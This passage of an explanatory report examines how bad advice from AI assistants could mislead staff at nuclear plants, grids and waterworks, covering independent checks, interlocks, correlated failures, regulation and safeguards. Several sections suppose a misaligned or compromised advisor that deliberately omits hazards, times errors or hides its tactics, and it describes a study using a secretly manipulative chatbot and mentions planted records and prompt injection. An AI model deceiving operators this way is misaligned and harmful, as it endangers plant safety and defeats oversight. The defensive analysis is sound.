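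Groupthink, in which a close group values agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives, is another source of dependence. *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024) describes several studies of it at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. In one, crews who stayed at their own workstations performed significantly better than crews who gathered around a single one. But the researchers had designed that study to answer other questions, so they ran a follow-up study.

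Five licensed crews each went through six complicated scenarios. The researchers varied where the shift technical adviser sat, whose job is to give the crew independent advice. The adviser sat beside the supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in another room, and could always see the plant data and hear the crew. The crews performed equally well in all three arrangements, but expert observers judged that advisers filled their independent role better from the other room. The observers saw groupthink in every arrangement, though less often in that one. With only five crews, the study could have missed a modest effect on performance.

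A human adviser in another room who can see the plant is in some respects what the plant's operators might want an AI adviser to be. The human adviser thinks separately from the supervisor, but if both consult the same AI, its answers may bring their views closer together.

Kaarstad and colleagues also interviewed two crews about how to avoid groupthink. Crew members said that stating something as fact too confidently can stop everyone else from considering alternatives, and they suggested that the leader speak last or not at all. Language models tend to write confidently whether or not they are right, and people usually consult them at the start of a discussion.

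### Sagan's case against adding more guards

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards may produce less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

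In common-mode error, a backup makes the whole system fail, as might happen if a newly added guard is working for thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief (an invented figure), the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1% in a force of ten and 5% in a force of 50. Social shirking means each guard does less because the others are there. Overcompensation means managers take bigger risks because the extra guards make the site seem safer.

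All three could apply to a plant where two people review an AI's advice. The shared AI is a common cause of error. Watson and Sides found shirking at the British site. Overcompensation would occur if a second reviewer halved the share of bad answers that get through, but reassured managers then let staff ask the assistant three times as many risky questions. The number of bad answers that get through would rise by half.

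Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported only two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work under certain assumptions, but not how strong it is at a real site. Sagan accepts that extra guards may still bring an overall benefit, and concludes only that their number needs careful thought.

Some separate checks have also worked, including the fresh look by the next shift's supervisor at Three Mile Island. The Department of Energy's guide reports that, in industry experience, double-checking important settings reduces unplanned shutdowns and similar events, although it gives no figures. But a second person does not always judge the situation afresh, as Enbridge's second analyst showed.

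### How to restore independence

In the earlier example, when both engineers rely on the same assistant, they both err on about 46 of every 10,000 questions.

The biggest improvement comes from separate evidence. Suppose the second engineer ignores the assistant, walks to the pump and measures the bearing's temperature by hand. If such a measurement misleads the engineer one time in 50, the chance that both engineers err falls to $0.0096\times0.02$, or about twice in 10,000. A second screen that shows the same sensor's reading doesn't count as separate evidence. Similarly, under the Department of Energy's guide, a plant may not exempt a valve from verification just because a light shows its position, though a verifier can use the light together with other readings.

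Even partial separation may help. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display.

The second person should also form a judgement before seeing the assistant's advice, for example by writing down a diagnosis. This prevents the priming that kept so many hospital checks from being independent. The trauma clinicians in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues worked in roughly this order, and they resisted good advice as well as bad. Resisting good advice is a problem for someone working alone, but it matters less in a pair, because a disagreement can send both people to look at the equipment.

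When nobody can measure the answer directly, it helps if the two people use different sources. To find out whether a type of sensor often reads high, one engineer could ask the assistant while the other reads the original fault reports or calls the manufacturer. Asking the same assistant again in different words is a weaker check, because the assistant may retrieve the same misleading report.

Finally, the second person has to be free to object. Suppose the engineer who measured the temperature finds that the bearing is hot but, three times in ten, says nothing because the first engineer is senior or the shift is running late. Both people then fail with probability

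$$0.0096\times(0.02+0.98\times0.3)\approx0.0030$$

or about 30 times in 10,000. Silence has wiped out most of the benefit of the measurement. The review by Zhao and colleagues notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's work. The Air Force avoids relying on courage alone, because it makes stopping a wrong act part of both people's duty. A plant could do something similar by letting either engineer keep the alarm open without having to prove that it is real.

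Checking takes time. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues timed took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, and almost none of them were independent. Going to a pump to check it could easily take longer. The Department of Energy tells sites to choose which equipment to verify according to the harm a wrong setting could do. Plants could choose which AI advice to check on the same basis, so that they check advice to dismiss a cooling pump alarm but not advice on the wording of a shift newsletter.

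For some slow decisions, two people can't judge fully independently. If an assistant recommends postponing an inspection by six months, the most useful evidence is the condition of the part, which nobody can see without doing the inspection. Two people can still make separate estimates from different records, but both may be missing the same data.

### Does a second AI model count as a second person?

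Under the existing rules, an AI doesn't count as the second person. The Department of Energy defines independent verification as a check by a separate qualified person. The Air Force requires each member of a pair to hold a personnel reliability certificate and to take immediate steps to stop a wrong act. A model that only gives advice can do neither.

Whether a second model would catch as many errors as a second person depends on how often the two models are wrong together. Suppose each engineer in the earlier example consults a different model, and each model is wrong on one question in 50. If the models' errors are independent, both engineers err about once in 11,000 questions, which is as good as two unconnected people. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both engineers err about once in 430 questions. If the two products run on the same underlying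 model and always make the same mistakes, the rate returns to once in 217.

Some overlap is likely, partly because different companies train their models on much of the same text. At a plant, both models would probably also search the same maintenance records, so an old note that wrongly blames a sensor could mislead both. An outsider could do the same by planting a single false note. And if staff paste the first model's answer into the second and ask whether it is right, they prime the second model much as nurses prime each other.

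Plants can measure the overlap with the method that Yang and Park used for people. Suppose engineers put 1,000 questions with known answers to both models, and each gets 20 wrong. With independent errors, they would expect less than one question that both models got wrong. If they find eight, the second model fails on 40% of the first model's errors, and

$$d=\frac{0.40-0.02}{1-0.02}\approx0.39$$

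which is between moderate and high dependence. This is a better basis for a decision than the number of suppliers. It covers only ordinary mistakes, however, not tampering or misalignment.

Agreement between two models can also make people less careful, as Sagan's argument about overcompensation would predict. If a single model is wrong on 2% of questions and an engineer accepts its wrong answers with probability 0.48, the engineer errs on 0.96% of questions. Suppose a second model shares half of the first one's errors, and the engineer always finds the truth when the models disagree but accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.9 when they agree. The engineer then errs on $0.02\times0.5\times0.9$, or 0.90%, of questions. The second model barely reduces errors because the engineer is more confident in answers the models agree on.

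A second model is probably most useful for finding disagreements, because when two models disagree, at least one is wrong and somebody should investigate. Even when they agree, a person should still measure the temperature. In the pump example, both models would have worked from the alarm and the repair history, and neither could have checked the bearing directly.

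## What still limits the damage once an operator has been misled?

A wrong command may still do no harm, because some barriers work regardless of what the operator believes. Interlocks can block an action, protective systems can shut equipment down, and spare generating capacity can make up for a lost power station. Procedures and licences add human checks, but most of these confirm who gave an order or whether the listener heard it correctly, not whether the order was wise. Engineers tend to plan for one failure at a time, so damage is harder to limit if the same bad advice misleads staff at many sites.

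### Barriers built into the equipment

Suppose a tank has an electric heater that can start a fire if the tank is nearly empty. An AI assistant tells the operator that the tank is full and that the low reading on the display comes from a faulty gauge. The operator believes this and presses the start button. But the heater has an interlock with its own level switch, and current flows only if someone has pressed the button and the switch is under liquid. The switch is dry, so the heater stays off, even though the operator is sincere, experienced and authorised to start it.

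The blocked command is a second sign that the tank is low, and a careful operator would go and check the tank. An operator who has just read that the level instruments are unreliable might instead decide the switch is faulty too and ask permission to bypass it.

An interlock checks only the conditions its designers chose. If it checks only that a tank is full before letting the heater start, it will allow the heater to start even when the tank holds the wrong liquid. This kind of interlock also does nothing until somebody gives a command, so it can't help when bad advice has persuaded the operator not to act.

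A safety instrumented system can still limit the damage because it has its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement passes a set limit, it puts the process into a safe state without waiting for an operator to act. The standard IEC 61508 grades these systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems in the lowest grade fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100, and those in the highest grade fail between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000.

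Protective relays on a grid detect abnormal currents or voltages and open breakers, often in a fraction of a second. A simple relief valve opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring, so it needs no software or electricity. Grid reserves are generators with spare capacity that can replace the lost power after a power station fails.

Some evidence suggests that these barriers work even when people have false information. In the Sandia pilot, automatic systems and procedures kept the simulated plant safe despite falsified indicators. But protective devices can also fail or spread a problem. The relief valve at Three Mile Island opened correctly and then stuck open. In the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected overloaded lines, which pushed more power onto other lines until those disconnected too.

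US reactor rules contain a real parallel to the heater. Under Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing framework, a plant may adjust its output to follow demand only if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately reject any demand that would challenge safe operation. According to the eCFR, the automatic system can be either a protection system with extra-conservative set points or a control system. Only the automatic options keep this layer of protection in place when bad advice misleads the operator.

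The same framework separates reactors that depend on staff to limit an accident from "self-reliant" ones. Advice that persuades an operator to do nothing should be much less dangerous at a self-reliant reactor.

### What the human checks verify

At existing US reactors, a licensed operator at the controls must also know about and consent to any use of equipment other than the controls that could affect the reactor's power, according to the eCFR as of June 2026. A misled maintenance engineer would therefore have to convince that operator before using such equipment.

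An approved procedure is a judgement somebody made in advance, with time to think. Enbridge's ten-minute rule was a good one. But no set of procedures covers everything, and following a licence rigidly could make an accident worse. Paragraphs (x) and (y) of the federal rule 10 CFR 50.54 therefore let a nuclear plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and it is allowed only if no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action beforehand. According to an NRC notice, a more senior person may approve it instead.

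A false explanation can appear to meet all of these conditions. If an assistant convinces the senior operator that the permitted remedy won't work, no permitted remedy is apparent to that operator. The rule leaves the decision to a qualified person, who still needs accurate information to make it well.

The NRC is changing its reactor rules, but apparently not those on emergency departures. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists the main changes, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff and less routine reporting, but mentions none to emergency departures. In October the NRC also issued a final rule amending Part 50, but it concerns reactor designs that other government departments have already authorised.

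Authentication establishes where a message came from. Reactor operators must have procedures for verifying that a warning of an aircraft threat is authentic, and for staying in contact with whoever sent it. A similar check would have exposed the hoax caller near Melbourne. Authentication does much less against a bad AI advisor, because the advice really does come from the product the company approved, even if an outsider has tampered with the model.

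Repeat-back shows only whether the listener heard an order correctly. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* let the listener repeat a spoken instruction in different words or ask to hear it again. When FERC (2015) approved this standard, it accepted flexible enforcement in normal conditions but no exceptions in emergencies. For an instruction broadcast to several parties, the sender only has to confirm that at least one of them received it.

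The standard applies to commands that change or preserve the state of grid equipment. According to FERC, a discussion of general information or possible options doesn't count as such a command, so the rule doesn't cover advice, whether it comes from a colleague or an AI. Repeat-back begins only after the misled operator has turned the advice into an order, and it helps other people carry out that order accurately.

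| Check | Who gave the order? | Did the listener hear it correctly? | Is it wise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers identify themselves, as at SnoPUD | Yes | No | No |
| Authentication of threat warnings | Yes | No | No |
| Repeat-back | No | Yes | Only if someone objects |
| Licensed operator's approval | Partly, by requiring a licence | No | If the operator has the facts |
| Approved procedure | No | No | In situations its writers foresaw |
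| Interlock | No | No | For the conditions it measures |

### Bypasses, maintenance and set points

Plants sometimes have to switch protection off. A technician may have to prevent a shutdown system from stopping the plant before testing it, and a broken sensor could otherwise keep a working machine idle for days. Staff therefore use authorised bypasses, normally with a time limit and a substitute precaution.

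Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protection system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, but staff bypass it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. The chance that it fails to act at a random moment of need is then

$$0.01+0.99\times0.001\approx0.011$$

which is 11 times higher than without the bypass. Nearly all the risk falls in those 88 hours. Bad advice may not arrive at random, either. People are likely to consult an assistant while they are repairing equipment, which is also when bypasses are most common. An assistant that wrongly calls a sensor faulty may even be the reason for the bypass.

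Maintenance affects protection less visibly. A shutdown system may stand idle for years, and if it breaks, nobody finds out until someone tests it or needs it. If hidden faults occur at a constant low rate $\lambda$ and staff test the system at intervals of length $T$, the system is out of order for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A safety system that develops one hidden fault per century on average and is tested yearly is out of order about 0.5% of the time. If staff accept advice to test it every four years instead, that rises to about 2%, and nobody would notice the difference in ordinary operation.

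A badly chosen set point leaves the protection working but makes it act too late or too often. If it often stops a healthy machine, staff have a reason to request more bypasses. Similarly, a grid's reserve may look adequate but be too small if the demand forecast behind it was too low.

An interlock works the same way whatever the operator believes, but it does depend on the beliefs of the people who design, test and adjust it. Changes to its design, testing or settings normally go through a review by engineers, who have days or months to consider them.

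### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

Engineers decide which interlocks a plant needs by doing a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong and how to prevent it. A hazard that the search misses may get no interlock.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that AI assistance can narrow this search for hazards even when everything the AI writes is correct. Its main example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics might list mechanical failures and collisions but overlook how people with dementia behave around a robot. Engineers who start from that list tend to think in its categories. They spend most of their time checking the listed hazards, and they doubt any others they find because the AI didn't mention them. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. Some vendors and consultants claim that AI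 can cut certification effort by 60% to 80%.

Siddique puts these effects into a simple model. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, the four effects multiply the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Together they find

$$0.65+0.35\times(0.8\times0.3\times0.7\times0.6)\times0.85\approx0.68$$

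of the hazards. The engineer notices only about 9% of those missing from the draft, and the result is worse than if the AI had not taken part. Other ways of dividing the work do better.

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI writes a draft, one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| AI only formats documents and checks cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
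| One engineer finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures are illustrative. Siddique chose plausible inputs and calls for experiments to measure the real ones. The 0.3 is especially open to question. It comes from assuming that reviewers spend 30% of their effort looking for new hazards, but reviewers often find the most in the first hours of a search, so they might find well over 30% of what a full search would.

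The comparison is also uneven, because the 88% comes from three engineers and the 68% from one. With three reviewers, the same formula gives 73% when the AI writes first. The 90% assumes that the engineer has full time for the initial analysis. If a tighter schedule made the engineer 15% less effective, the total would drop to about 81%, less than an unhurried engineer achieves alone.

According to the paper's formula, reviewing an AI's draft is as good as working alone only if the AI finds about 84% of the hazards. The paper states 74%, but that figure does not satisfy the formula. Siddique cites earlier research in which four leading language models wrote scenarios for one type of hazard study, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models are much more capable. If one found 90% of the hazards, it and a reviewer would together find 91%, so better models could largely solve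 the problem of ordinary oversights.

Better models would not solve this problem if the advisor were compromised or misaligned, because it could leave a single hazard out of the analysis on purpose. The reviewer would see a long list of hazards, all of them real. If many plants used the same model to draft their analyses, they might all lack the same interlock.

### The same mistake at 94 sites

Planners commonly design a grid to survive the loss of any one major element, such as a large power station or transmission line. Planning for only one loss is a reasonable way to save money when failures are mostly independent, because two rare failures seldom happen together. After the first loss, operators can adjust the grid to withstand another.

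A shared AI advisor weakens that assumption, as in the earlier example of 100 plants with identical copies. If there are 94 sites, one for each reactor in the US fleet that NIVA serves, and each has the same invented 1% chance of an error in a given year, the average is 0.94 errors a year. The chance that ten or more sites err in the same year is about 4 in 100 million if the errors are independent, and 1 in 100 if a single flaw makes every site err at once.

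That chance can be higher still if the errors come in smaller groups. Whenever ten or more sites err, they add at least ten to that year's count, so the average of 0.94 limits how often this can happen:

$$P(\text{ten or more})\le\frac{0.94}{10}=0.094$$

The chance of a widespread failure is highest, at roughly 1 in 10, if errors always affect exactly ten sites at once. Knowing only the average therefore leaves that chance uncertain by a factor of more than two million.

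Local barriers help, but less than the average suggests. Suppose the shared flaw has a 1% chance each year of appearing at all 94 sites at once, and that interlocks, alert staff or differences in equipment stop it at 19 sites out of 20. The average number of affected sites falls from 0.94 to under 0.05 a year. But in a year when the flaw appears, there is still about a 2% chance that it gets through at ten or more sites. The chance of this happening in any given year is therefore about 1 in 5,000, more than 4,000 times higher than for independent sites without barriers.

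This calculation assumes the barriers fail independently. If an AI-drafted hazard analysis omitted the same interlock everywhere, the chance could return to nearly 1 in 100.

### Would a widespread error be a catastrophe?

An error at ten sites could ruin ten bearings or cause a regional blackout. One argument for expecting a catastrophe is that protecting each site doesn't necessarily protect the network. A reactor that shuts down safely still stops supplying power. A grid with 3,000 megawatts in reserve could easily replace the output of one 1,000-megawatt reactor, but not of ten. If ten shut down, waterworks, hospitals and telephone networks would depend on backup power.

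Errors can also build up unnoticed until something exposes them all at once. If an advisor has persuaded many plants to postpone similar maintenance, the first severe heatwave could reveal the neglected equipment at all of them on the same afternoon. Shared weaknesses had this effect without AI in February 2021, when freezing weather disabled generators across Texas and the grid's operator had to cut power to millions of customers to prevent a complete collapse.

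ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) summarises NERC's annual assessment, which found that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing its margin for error. It links those risks to growing demand, changes in generation and more difficult operating conditions, not to AI advice.

Differences between plants limit how widely the same deception can cause damage. A false claim about one type of sensor is plausible only where that sensor is installed, and the same wrong instruction might be harmful at one plant, impossible to carry out at another and harmless at a third. Physical limits can also contain the damage. For example, a failed bearing can wreck a pump without damaging anything outside the pump room, especially if a spare pump starts.

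Timing is probably the best reason to doubt that ordinary mistakes would add up to a catastrophe. Suppose ten sites make mistakes in the same year, and each is out of service for three days. If the dates are random, there is about a 54% chance that at least two outages overlap, but practically no chance that all ten do. For a widespread failure, something has to make the errors coincide, such as extreme weather, a software update or deliberate choice. A compromised or misaligned advisor might be able to choose the timing, unlike one that is merely mistaken, but it would still have to mislead different people about different equipment at many sites before anyone compared notes.

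Based on these arguments, bad advice seems much more likely to cause expensive local damage than a national disaster. The arguments are less reassuring when sites share both a flaw and the trigger for it, and even less so if many sites lack the usual barriers. Past accidents offer little guidance on how often this would happen, because few involved plants that all took advice from the same source.

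The two sides also disagree about recovery. Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand within hours, and most customers had electricity again within days of the 2003 blackout. In both cases, most of the equipment was switched off but intact. Doel 4 was out of service for more than four months after its turbine overheated, although the damage was confined to one machine at one site. If protective systems shut equipment down in time, operators might recover from even a widespread error within days. Otherwise, many plants could need specialised parts and repair crews at the same time, and recovery could take far longer than after a single accident.

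## Which safeguards act on the advice itself, and do they work?

In experiments, prompt feedback and warning labels have each made people less likely to follow bad advice from an AI. Both have drawbacks, and nobody appears to have tested either on plant operators. Official guidance recommends many other safeguards, but there is little evidence on how well most of them work.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

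In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, but this advice doesn't cover an AI advisor, which doesn't formally make decisions. They also list recommendations that support operators' decisions as one use of AI. A plant could comply with the wording of the guidance by having an engineer sign every safety decision, even if the engineer always agreed with the model.

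Plants should also put the AI's recommendations through change management, check them against other sensors, and log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any person's or machine's. Someone investigating the ruined pump bearing could then find the sentence that misled the engineer.

The agencies prefer systems that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI a standing connection back in. This keeps an attacker from using the AI as a route to the controllers. But bad advice can still reach the plant through an engineer who reads it and acts on it.

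Suppliers should tell customers if they find any sign that their AI can give improper advice, such as a tendency to call working sensors faulty. Reports of security flaws wouldn't normally cover such a tendency.

Plants also need a way to operate without the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting minimum performance levels below which a plant goes back to other methods, and planning in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. When the AI only gives advice, the fallback is mostly the staff, and the agencies warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it and may overlook safety information that it has missed.

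The guidance covers mistakes and outside tampering, including poisoned data and prompt injection, but not a model that misleads staff to pursue its own aim. Some of the measures would still help, since staff can check advice against a thermometer whatever is wrong with the AI. Others work only if bad advice looks unusual. In the agencies' example of a maintenance system, an algorithm flags downtime predictions outside the normal range, but a well-chosen false recommendation would fall within it.

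### Which rules are binding?

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for infrastructure don't apply yet. The Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" AI, which under Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and override or disregard the output, among other things. They object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

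The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the delay covers AI used in critical infrastructure.

The amended Act leaves it unclear whether a maintenance assistant would count as high-risk. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance and performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A supplier could argue that its assistant only searches documents, and a regulator could reply that a false answer about an overheating pump puts people at risk. Classification also depends on the purpose the supplier intended, but an engineer may use the product for something else.

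Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An assistant that a private power company installed in 2026 could therefore stay exempt for years, depending largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

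EU law already requires every company that supplies or uses AI to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

In the United States, the binding rules on reactor licences and grid communications apply to the people who act on advice. They restrict who may handle a reactor's controls and how grid staff pass on orders, regardless of where the advice came from. New York's order to its utilities deals with AI directly, but so far it requires them to report on their AI systems, not to test them.

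| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it does about AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | Recommends human review, logs, other sensors and a fallback |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Binding from December 2027 | Require human oversight of AI that counts as a safety component |
| EU duty on AI literacy | Binding now | Requires measures to improve staff's understanding |
| New York's order to utilities | Binding now | Requires lists of AI uses and policies |
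| US reactor and grid rules | Binding now | Govern the people who approve actions and pass on orders |

### Labels on manipulative passages

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They recruited 500 US adults to ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, and analysed data from 488 after exclusions. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer participants towards a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages, and rated how true the belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

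The interface showed warnings to 238 of the 488. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a tag naming the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

People who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on average, while people who saw them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but reduced people's intention to act on the advice by only 0.52 standard deviations. People in the group with warnings offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, though these figures include messages sent before the first warning appeared.

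This is a large effect, but the tags came from a plan that the chatbot had to make before writing each reply. No plant could count on such tags being accurate, because a misaligned or compromised advisor might not report its tactics honestly. Smith and colleagues also tested whether a language model could identify the tactics from the conversation alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against two human readers, who agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

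A much better detector could still produce mostly false warnings, because manipulation in a maintenance assistant is presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 1,000 is manipulative, and that the detector flags 90% of those answers and 5% of the honest ones. The share of flagged answers that are manipulative is then

$$\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.05}\approx0.018$$

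or about one in 57. Staff would soon learn to ignore the flags, or they would waste time on good advice.

The experiment can't show how much good advice the labels would cause people to reject, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Someone who disbelieved everything it wrote would have done as well as someone who judged each reply carefully. The experiment also tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so the notice, a single warning at the start, may have produced much of the effect. The tags cover tactics like flattery and false scarcity, so they might not catch a calm, specific and false sentence about a temperature sensor.

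### Feedback and planted errors

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, promptly telling students whether the advice was right protected them well against a chatbot that was always wrong. But it also seemed to make a chatbot with a perfect record more persuasive the one time it was wrong.

Planted errors might offset this effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an AI's output to see whether its overseers notice, and giving those who don't a break or more training. At a facility, this would also keep the assistant's record from looking perfect. Someone would have to intercept every planted recommendation before work began, so it is safer to use a simulator than a live maintenance system. Too many planted errors would also teach staff to doubt good advice.

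Mitchell and colleagues propose this method but do not test it. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, which may mean their attention is slipping. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. An engineer who suspected this might leave the screen open for an extra minute without reading it.

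### Deciding before seeing the advice

They also recommend that people record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't anchor them. The closest evidence comes from the trauma clinicians, who had usually made up their minds before seeing the advice. They rarely switched, whether from a right answer to wrong advice (2 of 31 decisions) or from a wrong answer to right advice (15 of 66).

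Those rates give a rough idea of what the method costs. Suppose an engineer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an assistant does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the engineer decides first and then switches as often as the clinicians did, the share of correct final answers is

$$0.80-0.80\times0.05\times\frac{2}{31}+0.20\times0.95\times\frac{15}{66}\approx0.84$$

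An engineer who always accepted the advice would be right 95% of the time, but wrong every time the assistant was wrong. An engineer who decides first would still be right on about 75% of those questions. Deciding first therefore looks wasteful with an honest and accurate assistant, but very valuable with one that gives bad advice only when it matters.

A plant can avoid most of this trade-off by treating disagreement as a reason to measure something. In the same example, the engineer and the assistant disagree on 23% of questions. If measurements settle all of those correctly, the final answer is wrong only on the 1% of questions where both were wrong. The engineer should hide their first judgement from the assistant, because language models tend to agree with their users, and an assistant that repeats the engineer's mistake removes the disagreement that would have prompted a measurement.

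Staff may resent the extra step. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. A tired engineer could also type the first thing that comes to mind to see the answer sooner.

### Explanations that are easy to check

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators ask AI systems to document their reasoning, but say it is unclear whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. A longer explanation isn't necessarily a better safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the Ohio State experiment, the AI's notes on the patient data did not protect people from its wrong predictions.

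An explanation seems most likely to help when checking it is much quicker than redoing the task. An engineer might need an afternoon to check that "sensors of this type often read high", but only a minute to check that "a technician found this sensor reading 12 degrees high on 3 March", if a link opens the technician's report. The Greek grid assistant applied a similar principle to its numbers.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest training models to express uncertainty, but note that models have not done so reliably. They also suggest slowing users down with extra clicks or disclaimers. A prompt to verify every instruction, the simplest version of this idea, made no difference in Skitka and Mosier's experiment.

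Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little evidence about over-reliance on language models in real use, which they attribute partly to poor measurement. They don't expect better models to solve the problem, because errors become harder to detect as they get rarer and more convincing.

### Training and practice without the aid

Skitka and Mosier found that students followed fewer wrong instructions after training that explained automation bias, but missed just as many unannounced events.

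Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warning or preparing people in advance increased their resistance to persuasion by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. The labels in their experiment reduced the shift in belief by 0.50. Training therefore seems to help modestly, but it's unclear how well a lesson about persuasion would help people resist a false claim about a bearing.

The case for practising without the aid goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI. This should help them keep the skills they need to judge advice, but it hasn't been shown to make plant staff better at catching bad advice.

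A plant might lose little by working without its assistant one day in 20. If the assistant were as helpful as Skitka's aid, which added five correct responses per 100 events, the plant would lose about one correct response per 400 events. If it chose those days at random, it could also compare them with ordinary days to find out whether the assistant improves decisions at all.

### One recommendation from start to finish

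Suppose an assistant at a waterworks recommends postponing the oil change on a ventilation fan's gearbox from October to January. The job isn't urgent, so there is time for every check.

Before opening the recommendation, the engineer looks at the fan's records and writes down a judgement that the oil has a 40% chance of staying within its limits until January, so the plant should change it in October. The engineer doesn't show this to the assistant.

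The engineer then reads the recommendation, in which the assistant puts the chance at 90% and links to the manufacturer's instructions and a laboratory oil report from the spring. The engineer opens both, mainly to confirm that the report is about this fan and not the one beside it.

Because the two judgements differ, a technician takes a fresh oil sample, identifying the fan by the label on its casing. The laboratory sends the result straight to the engineer, so the assistant cannot summarise it wrongly. The oil is well within its limits.

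The maintenance supervisor looks at the laboratory result and the engineer's first judgement before reading the assistant's recommendation, which gives the supervisor some independence from the AI. The supervisor then approves the postponement through the plant's normal change process. The log records the question, the answer, its sources, the model version, the first judgement, the laboratory result and the names of the people involved.

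In January, the technician tests the old oil before draining it. This tests the advice better than checking whether the fan survived, because a gearbox can run for months on bad oil. The plant can then calculate a Brier score for both forecasts, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the oil lasted, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the oil lasted | Score if it didn't |
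|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 90% | $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$ | $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$ |
| Engineer, 40% | $(0.4-1)^2=0.36$ | $(0.4-0)^2=0.16$ |

One result means little, but average scores over many oil changes would show whose confidence deserves more weight. The scores cover only the postponements the plant accepted, because if it had changed the oil in October, nobody would have found out whether the old oil would have lasted until January.

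A good score also takes a long time to earn. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten has about a 4% chance of getting 30 recommendations right in a row ($0.9^{30}\approx0.04$). Even an excellent score doesn't justify skipping the sample when an error would be serious, because the assistant could be misaligned or compromised.

The supplier should not treat the supervisor's approvals as evidence that the advice was good. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired people approve confident summaries, and training on those approvals produces advice that people are even more likely to approve without scrutiny. The January oil test is better evidence because its result doesn't depend on how alert anyone was in October.

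The support for each step varies.

| Step | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | Indirect, from clinicians and from people working under time pressure | People may keep a wrong first answer |
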